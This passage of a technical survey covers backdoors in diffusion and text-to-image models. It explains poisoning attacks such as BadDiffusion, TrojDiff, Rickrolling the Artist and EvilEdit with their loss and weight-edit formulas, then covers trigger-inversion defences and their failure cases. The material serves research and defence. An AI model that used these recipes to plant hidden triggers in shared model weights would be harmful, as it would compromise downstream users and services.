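# Removing backdoors from diffusion models while preserving image generation quality

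## What a backdoor in a diffusion model is, and how a repair is measured

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by starting from random values and removing noise a little at a time. Stable Diffusion, an openly released system that turns written prompts into pictures, works this way. Training such a model from scratch is expensive, so many people download trained weights from a public repository such as Hugging Face and adapt them. An attacker can exploit this by training a backdoor into a model before uploading it. A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in the weights that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. The model generates what a clean model would on other inputs, but when the trigger is present it generates the attacker's target, which may be one fixed picture, an object or a style.

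*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) describes the attacker's two aims as high utility and high specificity, terms that later work has kept. High utility means the model's ordinary images are about as good as a clean model's. High specificity means the trigger reliably produces the target. A repair is meant to preserve utility and destroy specificity. Owners can try further training, pruning (deleting parts of the network) or editing weights directly. Each method acts on only some parts of the model, so it matters a good deal which part holds the backdoor.

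### How a diffusion model draws an image

Training begins by spoiling real images. Take a clean image $x_0$ and a timestep $t$ between 1 and $T$. The forward process mixes the image with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly one to nearly zero as $t$ rises, so $x_1$ is almost the original image and $x_T$ is almost pure noise. A network, the denoiser, receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise that went in. Its training loss is the squared error of that prediction, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights:

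$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2$$

This is the recipe of the denoising diffusion probabilistic model, or DDPM, which most of the attacks below modify.

Generation runs in the opposite direction. The sampler, a procedure with no weights of its own, draws $x_T$ from $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, runs the denoiser on it and subtracts a portion of the predicted noise. It repeats these last two steps on the result until it reaches timestep 0. The original sampler may take 1,000 steps, while faster ones such as DDIM take around 50.

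A text-to-image model adds a way for words to steer this process. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give a compact account of the parts of Stable Diffusion. A text encoder turns the prompt into a set of vectors $c$, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). Stable Diffusion takes this encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that learned to match images with their captions. An autoencoder compresses images into a smaller latent representation, and the denoiser works there instead of on pixels. Inside the denoiser, cross-attention layers combine the prompt vectors with the half-formed image:

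$$K = W_k c, \quad V = W_v c, \qquad \text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the image features, and $d_k$ is their dimension. The match between the queries and the keys $K$ determines how strongly each word affects each region of the image, and the values $V$ determine what the word contributes there. The matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ therefore store much of the association between words and appearances, and changing them can change how the model depicts a phrase.

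### Triggers in the starting noise

A denoiser can hold a backdoor that has nothing to do with words. In BadDiffusion, the attack of Chou and colleagues, the attacker fine-tunes every layer of a pretrained DDPM on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. Clean examples keep the usual loss. For poisoned examples the target image $y$ takes the place of $x_0$, and the forward process drifts towards the trigger $r$ as the noise grows:

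$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + (1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

At $T$ the target has faded away and what remains is $r + \epsilon$: Gaussian noise whose mean has moved from zero to the trigger. The loss changes to match. Writing $\alpha_t$ for the single-step factor whose running product is $\bar\alpha_t$, and simplifying the coefficient, it becomes

$$L_{\text{poison}} = \left\lVert \epsilon + \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\,r - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t, t) \right\rVert^2$$

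On a triggered input, the correct output is the noise plus a multiple of the trigger. Under the usual noise schedule, that multiple is about one half at $T$. The sampler is unchanged, and the altered predictions lead it to $y$. In one demonstration, the model generated the same cat whenever the starting noise contained a pair of eyeglasses, and ordinary faces otherwise.

*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) shrinks the noise as well as shifting it. The triggered input is $(1-\gamma)\delta + \gamma\epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the trigger and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The trigger can be a whole picture blended faintly into the noise, or a small patch in a corner. The denoiser still learns to predict plain $\epsilon$, and a special sampler accounts for the trigger's contribution. An attacker has to run that sampler to obtain the target, so testing a repair requires running it too. TrojDiff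 also widens the choice of target beyond one fixed image to include a class from the training data (any horse, say) or a class from outside it, such as handwritten sevens from a model trained on photographs.

BadDiffusion fails on some of the fast samplers, because they halve a term that its derivation relies on. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, repaired this for the attacker with a framework that covers many samplers, latent models and an older family of score-based models. The three attacks differ in their details, but Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-Cleanse*, fit them all to one formula:

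$$x^b_t = \hat\alpha_t\,x^b_0 + \hat\rho_t\,r + \hat\beta_t\,\epsilon$$

The attacker picks the three sequences of coefficients, and the defender does not see this choice. According to the survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024), BadDiffusion reuses the model's own noise schedule for the trigger, while TrojDiff gives the trigger a separate one.

*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) treats all three attacks as a distribution shift, in which triggered noise differs from ordinary noise by an offset proportional to the trigger, and the backdoored model preserves a matching offset from one timestep to the next. If this is right, a defender who recovers the trigger can train the model to remove the offset. Attacks have since come to need less poisoned data. *PureDiffusion* (2024) puts the usual share of poisoned training data at 5 to 20 per cent, and *TooBad* (2026)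 presents an attack that uses a far lower share and a trigger that is hard to see.

### Triggers in the prompt

Text triggers are more scattered. Attackers have put them into nearly every part of a text-to-image model that handles words.

BadT2I, the attack in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023), fine-tunes the diffusion model on poisoned pairs of images and captions. Different versions stamp a patch of pixels on the image, swap one object for another, or impose a style. In VillanDiffusion's text version, a phrase in the caption acts as the trigger. Chou and colleagues left the text encoder unchanged in that experiment, which showed that the diffusion model alone can hold a backdoor that responds to words.

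Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, did the reverse and altered only the text encoder. They start with two copies of the CLIP encoder, freeze one ($E$) and train the other ($\tilde{E}$) on a sum of two losses:

$$L = \underbrace{d\big(E(w), \tilde{E}(w)\big)}_{\text{clean prompts } w} + \beta\,\underbrace{d\big(E(y_t), \tilde{E}(v \oplus t)\big)}_{\text{prompts } v \text{ with trigger } t}$$

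Here $d$ measures the distance between two encodings, and the loss averages each term over many prompts. The first term preserves the encoder's behaviour on clean prompts. The second moves the encoding of every triggered prompt towards that of a text $y_t$ that describes the target. A single Cyrillic "o" in place of a Latin one can serve as the trigger, and one backdoor takes under two minutes to train.

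To the extent that the training succeeds, the denoiser receives the same vectors for a triggered prompt as for an ordinary request for the target. No change to the denoiser can then separate the two, so a repair there would have to stop the model from generating the target at all. Repairing the encoder is much easier. Since the rest of the pipeline is clean, an owner with a trustworthy copy of the original encoder could put it back, unless they have since fine-tuned the encoder for their own purposes.

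Personalisation backdoors exploit tools, such as Textual Inversion and DreamBooth, that let users teach a model a new subject from a handful of pictures. Textual Inversion learns a vector for a new word, while DreamBooth fine-tunes the model's weights. The 2023 paper *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* turns both into attacks. In its lead example, a model learns to generate a Chow Chow dog when prompted with "beautiful car". The backdoor is stored in whatever the tool changes, which may be only a single word vector.

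EvilEdit needs no training at all. It rewrites the cross-attention matrices so that a trigger phrase produces the response that belongs to another phrase. *REDEditing* (2025), a later attack in the same line, states the objective. With $W$ for a clean key or value matrix, $W'$ for the edited one, and $c_{\text{trig}}$ and $c_{\text{tgt}}$ for the two text vectors, the attacker solves

$$\min_{W'}\ \lVert W' c_{\text{trig}} - W c_{\text{tgt}} \rVert^2 + \lVert W' - W \rVert^2$$

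The first term plants the backdoor and the second keeps the edit small. For a single trigger vector, setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

$$W' = W + \frac{W(c_{\text{tgt}} - c_{\text{trig}})\,c_{\text{trig}}^{\top}}{1 + \lVert c_{\text{trig}} \rVert^2}$$

The correction acts on a text vector in proportion to that vector's overlap with the trigger vector. It barely affects unrelated prompts, so the edit is hard to notice. Someone who knew both vectors could subtract the correction, but the defender starts out knowing neither.

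SemBD, a 2026 attack by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, also alters $W_k$ and $W_v$. Its trigger is a prompt's meaning, specifically a combination of subject, action, object and scene. Because the user can phrase that combination in many ways, defences that look for a trigger word are less effective against it.

| Attack | Trigger | Where the backdoor sits | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Pattern in the starting noise | Denoiser | One fixed image |
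| TrojDiff | Picture or patch in the starting noise | Denoiser, with a special sampler to activate it | One fixed image, or a class of images |
| VillanDiffusion | Pattern in the noise, or a phrase in the caption | Denoiser | One fixed image |
| BadT2I | Text in the prompt | Fine-tuned diffusion model | A patch, an object or a style |
| Rickrolling the Artist | Character, emoji or word | Text encoder | A whole substitute prompt, or an added attribute |
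| Personalisation backdoors | New or existing words | Word vector or fine-tuned weights, depending on the tool | A subject learned from a few pictures |
| EvilEdit | Ordinary phrase | Cross-attention key and value matrices | Another object |

Pruning or fine-tuning the denoiser can act on the backdoors in most rows of this table, since cross-attention is part of the denoiser, but it cannot act on those in the text encoder. Editing the text encoder or cross-attention does not affect a trigger in the starting noise of a model that takes no prompt.

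### Added targets and replaced meanings

Some triggers had no meaning before the attack, such as a grey square in the starting noise or a nonsense token that makes the model add a patch to the picture. The target is added to what the model would otherwise have drawn, so the repair only has to break the link between trigger and target. The model can then treat the square as more noise, or ignore the token and draw the rest of the prompt as usual. The same is true when the target is a fixed image that fills the whole frame, because the random noise under the trigger did not represent any particular picture.

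Other triggers are ordinary language. A model with an EvilEdit backdoor may draw a zebra when the prompt asks for a "beautiful dog". Because the attack has overwritten the phrase's original meaning, removing the link to the zebra leaves the phrase without a meaning. A user who types it after the repair will expect a dog.

*Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a defender only breaks the link between trigger and target. It applied UCE, a concept-erasure method that rewrites cross-attention weights, to a model with the zebra backdoor, aligning the trigger phrase with an empty string. The attack's success rate fell from 46.8 per cent to 0.6 per cent, so by that measure the repair worked. But the images for triggered prompts remained far from those a clean model produces. Their FID, a distance for which lower is better, fell only from 134 to 116. UCE also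 brought the success rate close to zero against a BadT2I backdoor with a sentence as its trigger and a target that fills only part of the picture, and the triggered FID ended at 49.

The contrast fits the argument about lost meaning but does not test it cleanly. UCE also seriously damaged ordinary images when the BadT2I trigger was a single meaningless token, and lost meaning can't explain that damage. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of editing precisely around such a token.

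Whether a repaired model can reuse its own correct behaviour depends on the trigger's meaning. The object version of BadT2I replaces one object with another, but if the trigger is a separate token, the prompt without it still produces the original object, and the repaired model can do the same when the token is present. With "beautiful dog", the trigger itself describes the picture the user wants, so the correct picture has to come from another source, such as the model's remaining knowledge of dogs or a second model that the attacker never touched.

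### What the defender has to work with

Papers on repair make fairly uniform assumptions about the defender, who has white-box access (can read and change every weight) but does not know the attack. *TERD* (2024) points out that for noise triggers, both the trigger and the target are arrays of the same size as an image, and the attacker discloses neither. Some methods for text-to-image models assume more, for example that a detector has already flagged a suspicious prompt, or even that the defender knows the trigger words. These assumptions make the task much easier, so results that depend on them are not directly comparable with other results.

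Someone who downloads a model may have only a fraction of the images that trained it, or none. An and colleagues tested their repair with 10 per cent of the original training set, and then with the same amount of synthetic data generated by the backdoored model itself. The synthetic images did about as well, because an attacker who wants the model to pass inspection has to preserve its utility, which leaves it able to generate clean images good enough to use in the repair. Using synthetic images is safe enough when the trigger is a noise pattern, since randomly sampled noise will almost never contain it. It needs more care when the trigger is an everyday phrase that might appear in the prompts used to generate the images.

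An and colleagues argue that deleting a backdoored model and downloading another discards everything useful the model has learned. The argument is stronger for a business like the one Wang and colleagues describe, which unknowingly downloads compromised weights, fine-tunes them on private data and builds a service on the result. A fresh download might be clean, but it would lack what the model learned from the private data. A repair is therefore worth as much as what the owner has added since the download, and replacement may well be the better choice for someone who has added nothing.

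### The measures

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered generations that show the attacker's target. When the target is one fixed image, success can be checked automatically. An and colleagues count a success when the mean squared error between the output and the target falls below a threshold. Text triggers rarely have a single correct output, so a person or a model has to judge whether the image contains the target, such as a zebra. Struppek and colleagues doubted that a success rate could describe such backdoors well and measured similarity to the target instead.

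SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images by local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 when they are identical. Papers on noise triggers compute it between triggered outputs and the target image, so a good repair lowers the score.

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images by the statistics of their features in a pretrained image network. A lower score means the sets are more alike. Clean FID uses prompts or noise without the trigger and shows how much the repair harmed ordinary image quality. Triggered FID uses inputs with the trigger and shows whether the repaired model now generates what a clean model would. The reference set varies from paper to paper, so scores are mainly useful for comparisons within one paper. Chou and colleagues compare 10,000 generated images with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of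 tiny photographs. Wang and colleagues compare with the output of a clean reference model, and their four backdoored models score between 36 and 55 on clean prompts before any repair. Struppek and colleagues compare with real photographs, and clean Stable Diffusion scores 17.05 in their set-up.

CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's encodings of an image and a text. When the text is the user's prompt, a high score means that the image shows what the user asked for. Struppek and colleagues compare images with the attacker's target description, so a high score in their experiments means that the backdoor works.

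Each of these numbers can mislead when read alone. A model that produced only featureless grey images would have an ASR of zero. The size of a drop in ASR also depends on where it started, and the EvilEdit backdoor in the experiments of Wang and colleagues worked less than half the time before any repair. Changes in clean FID depend on the baseline too. When Chou and colleagues implanted BadDiffusion in a face generator by poisoning half of the training data, its clean FID was about 10 per cent better than the original model's. A repair that returned the FID to the original level would therefore look like a loss of quality when compared with the backdoored model.

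## Finding the trigger in a suspect model

Most repairs of models with noise triggers begin with trigger inversion, a search for the trigger. The defender adds an arbitrary pattern to the starting noise and adjusts the pattern by gradient descent until the model behaves as a backdoored model would. The resulting pattern, called the inverted trigger, helps the defender decide whether the model has a backdoor, and the later repair tries to counteract it.

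Defenders of image classifiers already used trigger inversion. A classifier has a short list of labels, and for each label the defender can search for a small pattern that makes the model assign that label to every image. A diffusion model has no such list, because its target could be any image. Truong and Le (2025) note in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* that inversion would be fairly straightforward if the defender knew the target. Four published methods do not require the target. Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion use traces that the attacker's training leaves in the denoiser's predictions, while Diff-Cleanse uses the finished images.

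### Elijah: a shift in the denoiser's output

An and colleagues built Elijah on the offset that a backdoored model preserves between triggered and ordinary noise. Write $\mu_b^t$ for the mean of the triggered inputs at timestep $t$, $\mu_c^t$ for the mean of the clean ones, $\tau$ for the unknown trigger and $\lambda^t$ for the scale of the offset. Then

$$\mu_b^t - \mu_c^t = \lambda^t \tau, \qquad \mu_b^{t-1} - \mu_c^{t-1} = \lambda^{t-1}\tau$$

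Here $t$ and $t-1$ are labels, not powers. Adding the offset to the denoiser's input should then move its average output by a multiple of $\tau$ as well. With $M$ for the denoiser and $x_c^t$ for a clean input,

$$\mathbb{E}[M(x_c^t + \lambda^t\tau,\, t)] - \mathbb{E}[M(x_c^t,\, t)] = \lambda^{t-1}\tau$$

Two simplifications make this usable. If the denoiser predicts noise, its average output on clean inputs is zero, so the second term drops out. And at timestep $T$ the defender knows the inputs exactly: clean ones are standard Gaussian noise, and triggered ones differ from them by the whole trigger, so $\lambda^T = 1$. At any other timestep the defender would first have to generate the inputs by running the model. An and colleagues therefore use $T$ alone and minimise

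$$\text{Loss}(\tau) = \big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)}[M(\epsilon + \tau,\, T)] - \lambda\tau \,\big\rVert$$

$\lambda$ is the share of the trigger that appears in the prediction. They tested values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1 on some of their models and chose 0.5, which gave the best detection.

*PureDiffusion* later supplied a derivation for BadDiffusion. Each forward step of that attack adds $(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\,r$ to the image, where $r$ is the attacker's trigger. Solving for the previous image shows that the reverse step has to subtract $\frac{1-\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\,r$. The standard sampler subtracts $\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$ times the denoiser's output. The two agree if the output contains $\lambda_t r$, with

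$$\lambda_t = \frac{(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t} = \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

This is the multiple from BadDiffusion's training loss, which is about one half at $T$ under the usual noise schedule. *TERD* describes Elijah's 0.5 as a compromise between 1, which it gives as the limit for BadDiffusion, and 0, the right value for TrojDiff. But *TERD*'s own formula for BadDiffusion gives 0.50 on this schedule, so Elijah's constant suits BadDiffusion well. The constant is wrong for TrojDiff because that attack trains the denoiser to predict plain noise even when the trigger is present.

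A one-pixel image shows how the loss separates models. Suppose the trigger is 2. At $T$ the input is nearly all noise, so a good clean denoiser returns roughly what it receives. At $\tau = 2$ its average output is 2, while $\lambda\tau$ is 1, so the loss is 1.0. A denoiser with a BadDiffusion backdoor outputs 1.0 on average there, so its loss is 0. One with an ideal TrojDiff backdoor would output 0 on average, so its loss would be 1.0, the same as the clean model's.

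The loss is also zero at $\tau = 0$, for clean and backdoored models alike, because unshifted noise produces an average output of zero. Elijah's loss does not penalise this useless solution. The algorithm only starts the search away from it, by drawing every value of $\tau$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and then takes a limited number of gradient steps (100 epochs for a DDPM). For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this starting point is about 32 units from zero, so an immediate collapse is unlikely but possible. In the one-pixel example, the clean model's loss is half of $|\tau|$, so gradient descent leads straight to zero. If the search on a backdoored model also ended at zero, the defender would see ordinary, varied images and pass the model as clean.

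The search returns a pattern for every model, even a clean one, so a separate test is needed to detect a backdoor. An and colleagues add the pattern to fresh noise, generate 16 images and compute two numbers: the average distance between pairs of images, and the total variation, which measures how noisy each image is. A backdoored model should score low on both, since it generates the same target image, with little noise, every time. A classifier trained on clean models and on models with a different attack then uses these numbers to label the model as clean or backdoored. Across 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, its accuracy was at least 98 per cent for every attack. When the defender had only clean models from which to set a threshold, accuracy ranged from 92 to 100 per cent.

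An and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit the reliance on $T$ alone by training that timestep cleanly and introducing the offset at $T-1$. The backdoor failed because the step at $T$, having learned no offset, did not pass on the shifted input that the next step needed.

Elijah's inverted triggers usually look different from the attacker's. An and colleagues infer that the model has learned its trigger imprecisely, so other patterns also activate the backdoor. A repair can use any of these patterns, provided that what the model learns about one carries over to the rest.

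### TERD: cancelling the unknown scale

TERD avoids having to choose $\lambda$. It starts from much the same general formula for the attacks as Jiang and colleagues use, with coefficients $a_t$ for the image $x_0$, $b_t$ for the noise and $c_t$ for the trigger. The defender knows $a_t$ and $b_t$, because the backdoor shares them with ordinary diffusion, but not $c_t$. (For TrojDiff, the search also has to estimate the factor that shrinks the noise.) After the attacker's training, the error in the denoiser's prediction on triggered inputs is a multiple of the trigger, which the defender doesn't know either:

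$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \epsilon \approx d_t\,r$$

Now take two samples of noise, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, and put the same candidate trigger into both inputs. Each error should contain the same $d_t r$, which disappears when one error is subtracted from the other. *TERD* minimises what is left:

$$L(r) = \big\lVert [\epsilon_\theta(x_t(\epsilon_1, r), t) - \epsilon_1] - [\epsilon_\theta(x_t(\epsilon_2, r), t) - \epsilon_2] \big\rVert - \kappa\lVert r \rVert$$

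By the triangle inequality, half of the first norm is at most the average of the attacker's training losses on the two samples. If the attacker drove those losses to zero, the first norm is also zero at the true trigger. Other patterns can also make the errors match, so a zero norm does not prove that a pattern is the true trigger. Subtracting $\kappa\lVert r \rVert$, with a small weight $\kappa$, lowers the loss for larger patterns, which keeps the search away from $r = 0$. Elijah avoids $r = 0$ only through its starting point.

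The paper argues that on a clean model the search ends close to zero. The one-pixel example shows that this is not guaranteed. If a clean denoiser returned its input exactly, its error would be $r$ on every sample, the two errors would cancel for any $r$, and the norm term would push the pattern away from zero. The claim depends on how real networks respond to inputs unlike their training data. The evidence for it is experimental, and clean and backdoored models separated well in the paper's own tests.

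There is one more unknown. To build $x_t$ the defender needs $x_0$, which for a triggered input is the attacker's target. TERD deals with this in two stages:

1. Estimation uses only timesteps in the last one per cent before $T$, where almost nothing of $x_0$ remains. Random Gaussian values stand in for the target, and $c_t$ is close enough to 1 to leave out. A proof in the paper shows that the distributions produced by the true and the substitute image never move further apart as $t$ grows. This stage runs for 3,000 iterations.
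2. Refinement uses the rough trigger to generate an approximate target with a ten-step DDIM sampler. The search puts this image in place of the random values near $T$. It also adds a second loss near timestep 0, where $x_t$ is practically the target itself. Because every sampler step is differentiable, gradients can flow back to the trigger. This takes another 1,000 iterations.

Averaged over three attacks, the distance between the inverted and the true trigger was 21.9 with estimation alone, 23.6 with refinement alone and 18.3 with both. For scale, a random noise array of CIFAR-10 size has a length of about 55. Refinement alone does worse because it has to optimise through many network passes from a random start. The gain over Elijah was greatest for TrojDiff, where Elijah's constant fits worst and the distance fell from 22.6 to 4.3. For BadDiffusion it fell from 32.9 to 20.7. The search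 took between 11 and 25 minutes on one data-centre GPU, under one per cent of the time needed to train the model.

TERD then tests the model for a backdoor using only the inverted trigger, not images. It measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a distance between probability distributions, between triggered noise and standard noise at each pixel. If the trigger leaves the variance of the noise unchanged, this divergence equals $r_i^2/2$ at pixel $i$. A trigger spread over the whole image raises the average of these values, and a small patch raises their variance. The test correctly classified all 100 clean and 120 backdoored CIFAR-10 models.

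The framework uses the inverted trigger to reject any starting noise that is more probable under the triggered distribution than under the ordinary one. This can protect a service whose operator sees all incoming noise, but it does not remove the backdoor from the weights.

### PureDiffusion: more of the denoising sequence

Elijah looks at a single timestep, and TERD at narrow bands at the two ends of the sequence. PureDiffusion draws on a longer stretch. Since the formula for $\lambda_t$ gives the expected offset at every timestep, the defender can require the candidate trigger $\delta$ to produce the right offset at many of them:

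$$L_{\text{MDS}} = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t(\delta,\epsilon), t) - \lambda_t\delta \rVert^2$$

To obtain $x_t$, the defender adds $\delta$ to the noise at timestep $T$ and has the model denoise the result down to timestep $t$. Backpropagating through all those steps uses a lot of memory, so Truong and Le use only the first 50 denoising steps, which they find carry the most information about the backdoor. With that limit, an inversion takes about 40 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

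The scale $\lambda_t$ does not depend on the trigger's shape or size, which also makes it possible to measure. The defender picks a surrogate trigger $\hat\delta$, implants it in a copy of the suspect model, and observes the copy's output when $\hat\delta$ is present. The least-squares estimate of the scale is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\cdot\hat\delta}{\lVert\hat\delta\rVert^2}$$

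However, the scale depends on the attack. Truong and Le derive different formulas for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, so a defender who uses them has to guess the attack or try each in turn. A defender who measures the scale instead still has to choose an attack to implant the surrogate.

A second loss, $L_{\text{DC}}$, compares the model's predictions for two noise samples and cancels the common part, much as TERD does. Used alone, $L_{\text{MDS}}$ produced triggers that reached the target in 92.8 per cent of generations but were 29.8 units from the attacker's trigger. $L_{\text{DC}}$ alone reduced the distance to 19.3 units, but its triggers reached the target in only 72.9 per cent of generations. Truong and Le run $L_{\text{MDS}}$ first and then $L_{\text{DC}}$, which gives a 93.1 per cent success rate at a distance of 18.3 units.

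So how closely a pattern resembles the attacker's trigger does not determine how well it activates the backdoor. In one test in the shorter *PureDiffusion* paper, the trigger was a 14-pixel stop sign and the target was a hat. PureDiffusion's and Elijah's patterns were almost equally far from the stop sign (38.8 and 39.7 units), but PureDiffusion's had a success rate of 87.5 per cent, the same as the stop sign itself, while Elijah's reached 50 per cent. The success rates in that paper move in steps of 6.25 points, as they would with 16 images each, so small differences mean little. But in the longer paper too, PureDiffusion's patterns worked better than the attacker's in nearly half of the scenarios. This supports An and colleagues' view that a backdoor responds to a range of patterns.

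### Diff-Cleanse: outputs that are too alike

The methods above need some account of how the attacker trained the model. Jiang and colleagues start instead from what every noise trigger is for. It makes a model that normally draws varied images draw the same image, or images of the same class, again and again. Their method, Diff-Cleanse, looks for any pattern that has this effect. It generates a batch of images with the candidate pattern and passes them through a pretrained image encoder, which turns each image into a vector $z_i$. The similarity loss is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs in the batch of $N$ images:

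$$\ell_s = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(z_i, z_j)$$

The loss is zero when all the vectors point the same way. Gradients run from the images back through the sampler to the pattern.

This search is unreliable on its own because clean models also contain such patterns, which Jiang and colleagues call natural triggers. Natural triggers arise in ordinary training and lead the model to generate near-identical images that usually make no sense to a person, such as a plain black frame or noise. Artificial triggers are those an attacker plants, and their targets are normally recognisable pictures. A backdoored model contains both kinds, so the search can easily settle on a natural one.

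To steer it away, Jiang and colleagues add an entropy loss. Entropy here measures how varied an image's content is: it is very low for a black frame, highest for random noise, and somewhere in between for photographs or handwritten digits. With $H_i$ for the entropy of image $i$,

$$\ell_e = \sum_i \big[\max(H_i - 8.5,\, 0) + \max(0.1 - H_i,\, 0)\big]$$

The entropy loss is zero for images with entropy between 0.1 and 8.5. These limits are loose, and tightening them to 1.0 and 7.5 made little difference. Removing the loss lowered detection accuracy from 100 to 65 per cent for BadDiffusion, from 97 to 51 per cent for VillanDiffusion and from 100 to 75 per cent for TrojDiff. In the failed cases, the inverted trigger produced plain colours or noise. The loss assumes that the attacker's target image is neither of these, so a backdoor whose target is a blank image might go undetected.

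Diff-Cleanse checks for a backdoor by measuring how many of the generated images resemble one another. It counts two images as alike when the cosine similarity of their vectors exceeds 0.9, and reports a backdoor when the resulting ratio reaches 0.5. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, and accuracy was at least 97 per cent for every attack. The method also detected all the TrojDiff backdoors that target a class, although the inverted triggers produced the target class in only 71 to 73 per cent of generations.

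Jiang and colleagues also point to a practical advantage of inversion. When it succeeds, the defender can see the attacker's target, which gives the owner more reason to alter a working model than a detector's suspicious score alone.

### Where the searches fail

Most early tests used small boxes or signs as triggers. Truong and Le added harder triggers, including a larger stop sign and warning signs, and compared the three methods that analyse the denoiser's predictions. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that each method recognised.

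| Attack | Triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Default | 89.1 | 96.2 | 100 |
| BadDiffusion | Difficult | 25.0 | 11.7 | 92.6 |
| TrojDiff | Default | 43.2 | 92.5 | 100 |
| TrojDiff | Difficult | 15.9 | 65.5 | 98.3 |
| VillanDiffusion | Default | 11.5 | 88.9 | 100 |
| VillanDiffusion | Difficult | 8.2 | 5.8 | 76.2 |

Truong and Le tested methods that compete with their own, and they chose the difficult triggers themselves. Their figures for Elijah are far below those that An and colleagues reported for the same three attacks. However, other groups have also found Elijah weak against VillanDiffusion. Jiang and colleagues measured a detection accuracy of 50 per cent on latent models and 62 per cent on one group of CIFAR-10 models. Elijah's inverted triggers produced the target in at most 12 per cent of generations for any VillanDiffusion group, even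 where detection was perfect. The evidence on TrojDiff conflicts. Jiang and colleagues found that Elijah was 100 per cent accurate when the target was a single image, while Truong and Le found 58 per cent accuracy with the default triggers. The two groups trained different models and detectors, which evidently affects the results a good deal.

The difficulty of recovering a trigger depends on the target image as well as the trigger's shape. In one set of DDPM tests, Truong and Le paired the same warning sign with two targets, a cat and a hat. TERD's inverted trigger worked in 97 per cent of generations for the cat and none for the hat, while Elijah's worked in 95 and 78 per cent. When a large stop sign was paired with the hat, both methods failed completely, but PureDiffusion's trigger worked in 69 per cent of generations. A defender cannot tell in advance which kind of pair a suspect model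 contains.

Low poisoning rates (the share of the training data that the attacker corrupts) are a second weak point, though the papers disagree about how serious it is. An and colleagues detected BadDiffusion at every rate they tried between 5 and 90 per cent, and *TERD* reports perfect detection down to 2 per cent, below which the attacks it tested no longer worked. Truong and Le found that at about 10 per cent both methods had trouble recovering a trigger that produced the target, while PureDiffusion still did fairly well. The results may differ partly because the groups measured different things, since an inverted trigger can be distinctive enough to reveal a backdoor but too weak to activate it reliably.

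Faint triggers cause problems mainly for detectors that judge the size of the inverted pattern. *TERD* tested this by scaling triggers down. Detection got worse when a TrojDiff trigger shrank to a tenth of its strength, but so did the model's ordinary images, because triggered and clean noise became similar enough for the model to confuse them. *TERD* concludes that the worse images would reveal such an attack. That is reasonable for weakened versions of the older attacks, but it may not hold for attacks designed around a faint trigger.

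Truong and Le ran such a test with triggers constrained to resemble Gaussian noise. A detector based on the inverted pattern, like TERD's, identified 24 per cent of the backdoored models, while one based on the generated images identified 97 per cent. The inversion had therefore largely succeeded, but the pattern-based detector had failed to recognise the result. When the model had three different targets, the image-based detector's rate fell to 52 per cent because the outputs were no longer uniform, while the pattern-based detector's rose to 97 per cent. Flagging a model when either test was positive kept the detection rate at 97 per cent or above in both cases.

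Good results on visible patches at poisoning rates of 5 per cent or more are weak evidence that trigger inversion would work against an attack like *TooBad*, which needs neither a visible patch nor a poisoning rate that high.

Some repairs tolerate a poor inversion better than others. Jiang and colleagues found that their pruning still removed the backdoor when the inverted trigger was only weakly effective. A training-based repair may have nothing to undo if the pattern it uses has no effect on the backdoor. If inversion fails so badly that the model passes as clean, the owner will not attempt a repair.

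### Locating trigger words in a prompt

Inversion by gradient descent suits noise triggers because the defender can change each value of the noise array gradually. A prompt consists of separate words and can't be changed gradually from "car" to "dog", so defences for text triggers usually start from a prompt that already looks suspicious and identify which of its words activate the backdoor. This task, called trigger localisation, is easier than inversion, but it requires a triggered prompt, whereas inversion requires only the model.

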